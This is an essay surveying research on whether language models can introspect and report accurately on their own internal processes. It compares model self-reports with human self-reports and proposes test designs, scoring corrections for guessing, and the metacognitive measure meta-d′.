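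Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects only the second, because of what the hidden processes might lead to. Human ones evolved slowly in similar environments, so they are stable and much alike from person to person. They wouldn't lead anyone to turn the universe into paper clips, as an AI might if it found a strange way to fulfil its instructions. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill also worries that they could invent new forms of discrimination and hide them behind plausible explanations.

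Human processes are less uniform than Hill suggests, at least for skills. Speakers make "r" with different tongue shapes, and people choosing between homes used several different methods. Human processes are also not always safe, since a loan officer can be prejudiced. But people have long experience of human prejudice and know roughly where to look for it, while nobody has that kind of experience with a model released last month. Hill adds that people should be just as wary of a new kind of human whose minds varied and changed as fast as AI does, so the stricter demand is not a prejudice against machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that higher standards of transparency for algorithms are sometimes justified.

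### How models differ from people

A person who cannot introspect can guess from what people generally do, and her guess is often right because she is a person too. A model learns the same explanations from human writing, but they describe a different kind of system. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed steps such as brainstorming and revision, and said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. Its claim to have chosen a simple rhyme scheme is harder to dismiss, because the rhymes in a poem's opening lines do influence the lines a model writes next.

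A plausible explanation is weaker evidence of introspection when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Tests therefore need cases in which the usual human explanation is wrong. Plunkett's group created such cases by giving models random preferences, which common sense could not predict.

People also practise putting skills into words when they teach each other, because they see where a learner goes wrong and improve the description. Sceptics doubt that training teaches models to describe themselves well in a similar way. In pretraining, a model predicts what other people wrote, so knowledge of its own workings would help it little. Later training rewards answers that users like or that are correct, and a model can often spot bad reasoning by rereading its own text, without monitoring its activations. Even a model that did monitor its activations might not use that information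 when it writes "I", because "I" referred to someone else in most of its training text.

These are reasons to expect poor self-reports from ordinary training, but they are not conclusive. Robert Long proposed in 2023 that developers train models to introspect, and several studies have since trained models to report their internal states, as Lederman and Mahowald note. Training can also produce useful abilities unintentionally. Gemma 3 could tell trials with an injected concept from trials without one only after its post-training, which was not meant to teach it this. But even people with experience teaching a skill may describe it poorly. Surgeons left out most of the decisions when they taught an emergency operation.

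Researchers can record and change a model's activations, which gives them a great advantage over psychologists, who have to infer mechanisms from behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that a model's internal computations are fully observable, and they think it realistic to ask for evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers. The limits of Anthropic's tracing method show that researchers can observe every activation without understanding the computation. But they don't need to understand all of it to test whether a report depends on a state, because they can change the state and ask again.

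Researchers can also make such changes during training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that this makes models' reports depend more on the states they describe, so a report is less likely to be accurate for some unrelated reason. The results do not settle whether models have privileged access to their own states before such training. The paper suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's responses.

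How accurate a model's self-reports need to be depends on what people use them for, not on how accurate human self-reports are. All 12 models that Young tested acknowledged hints more often than Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord, but an auditor relying on even the best of them would miss about one influential hint in ten. A single model may also serve millions of people, so it can repeat the same mistake about itself far more often than any one person could.

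When the stakes are high, people do not rely on human self-reports alone. A hospital can film an operation and track how patients recover, and a bank can audit its loan decisions. So the flaws in human self-reports are a reason to seek independent records of what both people and models do, and they do not justify holding models to a lower standard.

### What should count as introspection

Researchers have to decide what a successful report would show before they can design a test. Comşa and Shanahan call their definition of introspection "lightweight" because it requires a report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, but doesn't require privileged access. They want to avoid the disputed idea that people observe their own minds directly. Their definition allows for the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that people understand themselves much as they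 understand others, by interpreting behavior.

Comşa and Shanahan count a model's judgment of its own temperature in their test as introspection, but not Gemini's account of writing the poem, which they think imitates the way people talk about writing. When they asked an older Gemini model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. It did better when it first wrote a sentence to judge from. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and correctly answered "low". The temperature affected the answer by shaping the sentence the model judged from.

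Song and colleagues object that a model judging itself by reading its own output is no more useful than an outside evaluator reading the same output. They think introspection matters because it could make outside evaluators unnecessary, so they require it to involve privileged access.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection requires a subject who persists throughout the process, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is a series of separate processing events that may take place in different data centres. She also holds that a person who is truly introspecting cannot be mistaken about whose mental state it is. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote could make that mistake, because the same reasoning would work just as well on another model's sentence. Finally, she objects that lightweight definitions of introspection are too broad because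 they would also cover ordinary self-regulation, such as a laptop slowing itself down when it detects that it is overheating.

Many human reports about skills would not count as introspection by Zakharova's standards either. Typists took credit for corrections that a computer had made, so they were wrong about whose action they were describing. Zakharova could accept this, because she is defining a special kind of self-knowledge and doesn't have to claim that every self-report expresses it.

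Practical testing doesn't yet require settling whether a model is a persisting subject, since a model with no memory of yesterday might still report correctly on its present state. Whether a test should check for privileged access depends on its purpose. A developer who hopes to learn something that outsiders cannot easily find out needs this stricter test, but a user who wants a correct explanation can use one that another model could have given.

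### Five rules for designing a test

Researchers should compare people's and models' answers to questions at the same level. The dispute over how much expert golfers think arose partly from comparing reports of strategy with reports of mechanics. A model asked "How did you get 95?" could answer at any level. It is clearer to ask whether it used any intermediate results, or which part of the prompt affected its answer, and to compare its replies with people's answers to the same questions. Comparing a model's knowledge of its activations with a person's knowledge of her taste in homes would hold the model to a stricter standard.

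Every score for a model's self-reports should be compared with an observer's score. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, women reported very accurately what had affected their judgments of an applicant's intelligence, but observers who had never seen her file were just as accurate. A weak observer would make the model's self-knowledge look better than it is, so the observer should be a capable model with the same evidence and training as the model being tested, and ideally nearly identical to it. If the input might reveal the answer, researchers can also check how well a simple classifier does with the input alone, as Singh and colleagues did.

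The model must be free to say "I don't know". People who had to say yes or no about where they had looked could only guess if they had forgotten, and a model that has to give a reason is in a similar position. The scoring must not encourage guessing either, as it does when a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, that threshold rises to 75%. Researchers should also include some questions that the model can certainly answer, because training may have taught it to deny knowledge that it has.

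Omissions and errors need separate scores. Surgeons left out half the actions when they taught the emergency operation, but that does not make what they said false. For a model, researchers can measure the share of real causes that an explanation mentions and the share of mentioned causes that are real. If four things influenced an answer and the model names two of them, it has covered half the causes and said nothing false. If it also names two invented causes, it still covers half, but half of what it says is false. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 had both faults, since it left out the rough estimate near 92 and described carrying a 1, which it had not done. To count omissions, researchers need a list of causes that does not come from self-reports. The study of surgeons had no such list.

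Finally, researchers should check whether asking for a description changes performance. Describing a robber just before a line-up made people worse at picking him out, and GPT-4o did worse on several tasks when it reasoned in writing first. Researchers can test for such effects by running the task with and without the request. This is easier with models than with people, because researchers can save a conversation, ask one copy of the model to explain itself and let another continue without the request. A request made after an answer cannot have changed that answer, but a model warned in advance that it will have to explain itself may give an answer that is easier to justify.

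### Correcting scores for guessing

Tests with different numbers of options give different scores to someone who knows nothing. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Her expected score is k + (1 − k) × chance, where chance is the probability that a guess is right. Solving for k gives the score corrected for guessing:

corrected score = (correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

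A corrected score of 0 means that she did no better than guessing, and 1 means that every answer was right. In the tongue-position task that Li and colleagues used, the average score was 72.5% and chance was 50%:

(0.725 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

The best participant scored 94%, which corrects to 0.88, and the worst scored 41%, which corrects to −0.18. Someone with no knowledge would get a corrected score of about zero by guessing, so a negative score reflects bad luck, a mistaken theory or a disagreement with the answer key.

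In Morris and colleagues' first study of homes, 35% of people named their whole choice method correctly, and chance was one in six:

(0.35 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.22

The scores on the tongue and choice tasks are not directly comparable, so they don't show that people know the positions of their tongues twice as well as they know how they choose. The choice question counted an answer as correct only if the person was right about three shortcuts at once. Someone who judged each shortcut correctly 70% of the time, which is close to the score on the tongue task, would get all three right only about 34% of the time if the judgments were independent. The answer keys also differ. The tongue task uses a standard description of English, which may not fit a particular speaker, while the choice task uses a statistical model fitted to each person's choices, which sometimes identifies the wrong method.

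The formula also assumes that people who do not know an answer guess at random, but most catchers, for example, seem to have relied on a theory that was right for some throws and wrong for others. Correcting for chance removes only the benefit of random guessing, so the score still includes answers that people got right by applying a theory.

Using the observer's score in place of chance also removes some of that benefit. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted features of its own answers 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o given the same training. The formula gives 0.24, so Llama closed about a quarter of the gap between the outsider's score and a perfect one. For GPT-4o's advantage over Llama in predicting GPT-4o, the formula gives 0.20. The two figures are reasonably comparable because the task was the same.

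### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Self-reports that are often wrong can still be useful if the person or model is less confident in the wrong ones. But catchers were about as confident in their wrong descriptions as in their right ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity.

A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor measure of this ability. Singh and colleagues note that the correlation can arise just because both depend on the evidence for the answer. It also tends to be higher when the task is easier, so a better radiologist may seem to know herself better when she is only better at reading X-rays. In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a measure called meta-d′ (read "meta-d-prime") that takes account of this. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart, such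 as X-rays with and without a nodule:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often she reports a nodule when there is one, and the false alarm rate is how often she reports one when there is none. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The same formula works for concept injection. Before post-training, Gemma 3 reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, which gives a d′ of 0. After post-training, and with the activation pattern for refusals removed, it detected 63.8% of injections with a false alarm rate of 7.3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

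To find meta-d′, researchers compare how confident the radiologist was when she was right and when she was wrong. They then work out what d′ would produce that pattern in an ideal rater, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer. If her d′ is 2 but her confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal rater's would with a d′ of 1, her meta-d′ is 1. Dividing it by her d′ gives a metacognitive efficiency of 0.5. An efficiency of 1 would mean her confidence made full use of the evidence behind her answers. Efficiency can exceed 1 if she has further information, such as noticing straight after answering that she pressed the wrong button.

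Researchers could apply this to a model's self-reports by asking it a question with two possible answers, such as whether a hint changed its reply, and then asking how sure it is. The d′ score would measure how accurate the self-reports were, and meta-d′ would measure how well the model's confidence distinguished accurate reports from inaccurate ones. If the questions are ordinary ones, such as sums, meta-d′ does not measure how well the model describes its methods. Claude could be unsure of exactly the sums it gets wrong and still falsely claim that it carried the 1 when adding.

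A high meta-d′ does not prove privileged access either. People judging their own memory often rely on shallow cues such as familiarity, and an outsider may also know which questions are hard. Comşa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and comparing the answers, but anyone who can run the model could do the same. Researchers should therefore have a second model rate its confidence in the first model's answers.

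### Bringing back Nisbett and Wilson's observers

A proposal posted on an online forum in August 2026 calls for research on model introspection to bring back outside observers, which Nisbett and Wilson used. According to the proposal, no experiment on models has included them, but this claim covers only the posts under the forum's introspection heading, of which the proposers counted 22 as being about language models. Binder's group had already made comparisons with outside observers in 2024, and Song and colleagues did so for temperature in 2025.

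The proposed test uses a model that keeps a memory between conversations. The model would predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would decline a certain request the following week, and observers would make the same predictions from records of its past conversations. Researchers would hide the model's predictions from it afterwards so that it couldn't simply act to fulfil them. They would later put the unchanged model in those situations and subtract the observers' accuracy from the model's. Nobody had run the test when the proposal appeared.

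The proposal sensibly gives the observers more of the model's history than the model has access to, so the model could not outscore them just by having more evidence about its past behaviour. The plan to publish both scores is also sensible, because a tie can mean that both sides did well or both did badly. Nisbett and Bellows found ties of both kinds.

However, this differs from Nisbett and Wilson's test, which asked people why they had done something, not what they would do. A shopper may correctly predict which coffee she will buy next week and be wrong about why she prefers it. The proposers argue that predicting a future choice requires a model of oneself, because a choice that does not exist yet cannot be read off from anything. But an AI model could instead silently run through the situation, as Binder's models may have done, or rely on memories of similar occasions.

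A closer replication of the human studies would introduce a known cause and ask both the model and outside observers whether it affected the model's behavior. Karvonen's group came close to this with their edited prompts, and their models did no better than outside observers.

Another proposed experiment would test whether self-reports affect what a model does next. It would compare passages in which the model reports that it is drifting off topic and corrects itself with similar passages in which it makes no such report. Because the researcher doesn't control when the model makes a report, whatever prompted the report might also have caused the correction. Asking for reports at random moments would solve this problem.

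### Teaching a student from the description

Another suggestion is to test a model's description of a skill by giving it to a student that lacks the skill. The better the student then performs, the higher the description scores, and developers could use these scores to train both the student and the model that wrote the description. This approach is appealing because nobody has to trace the describing model's computation. A student without common sense would also expose omissions in the description, as early expert systems did.

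But a lesson can work without accurately describing how the teacher performs the skill. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would teach a child to add, even though Claude doesn't add that way. If developers rewarded the teacher for the student's success, they would be training it to give good lessons, whether or not those lessons described its own method. A language model student may also know much of the skill already, so researchers would need to test how well it does with no description and with a textbook description.

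Comparing the student's mistakes with the teacher's would make this a better test of truth. When Claude Opus 4.1 added very long numbers, most of its errors were next to columns that added up to 9 or 10. A student who learned Claude's real method should make similar errors, while one who learned to carry from right to left should not. The comparison would still not be conclusive, because different methods can produce similar mistakes.

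Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the teacher. For example, they could train it to prefer flats with low ceilings, ask it for a new description of how it chooses, and see whether a student following that description also chooses such flats. Another student could follow a description written by an observer who had watched the teacher choose. If the teacher's description helped a student match its choices more closely than the observer's did, it would contain information that the observer had been unable to work out.
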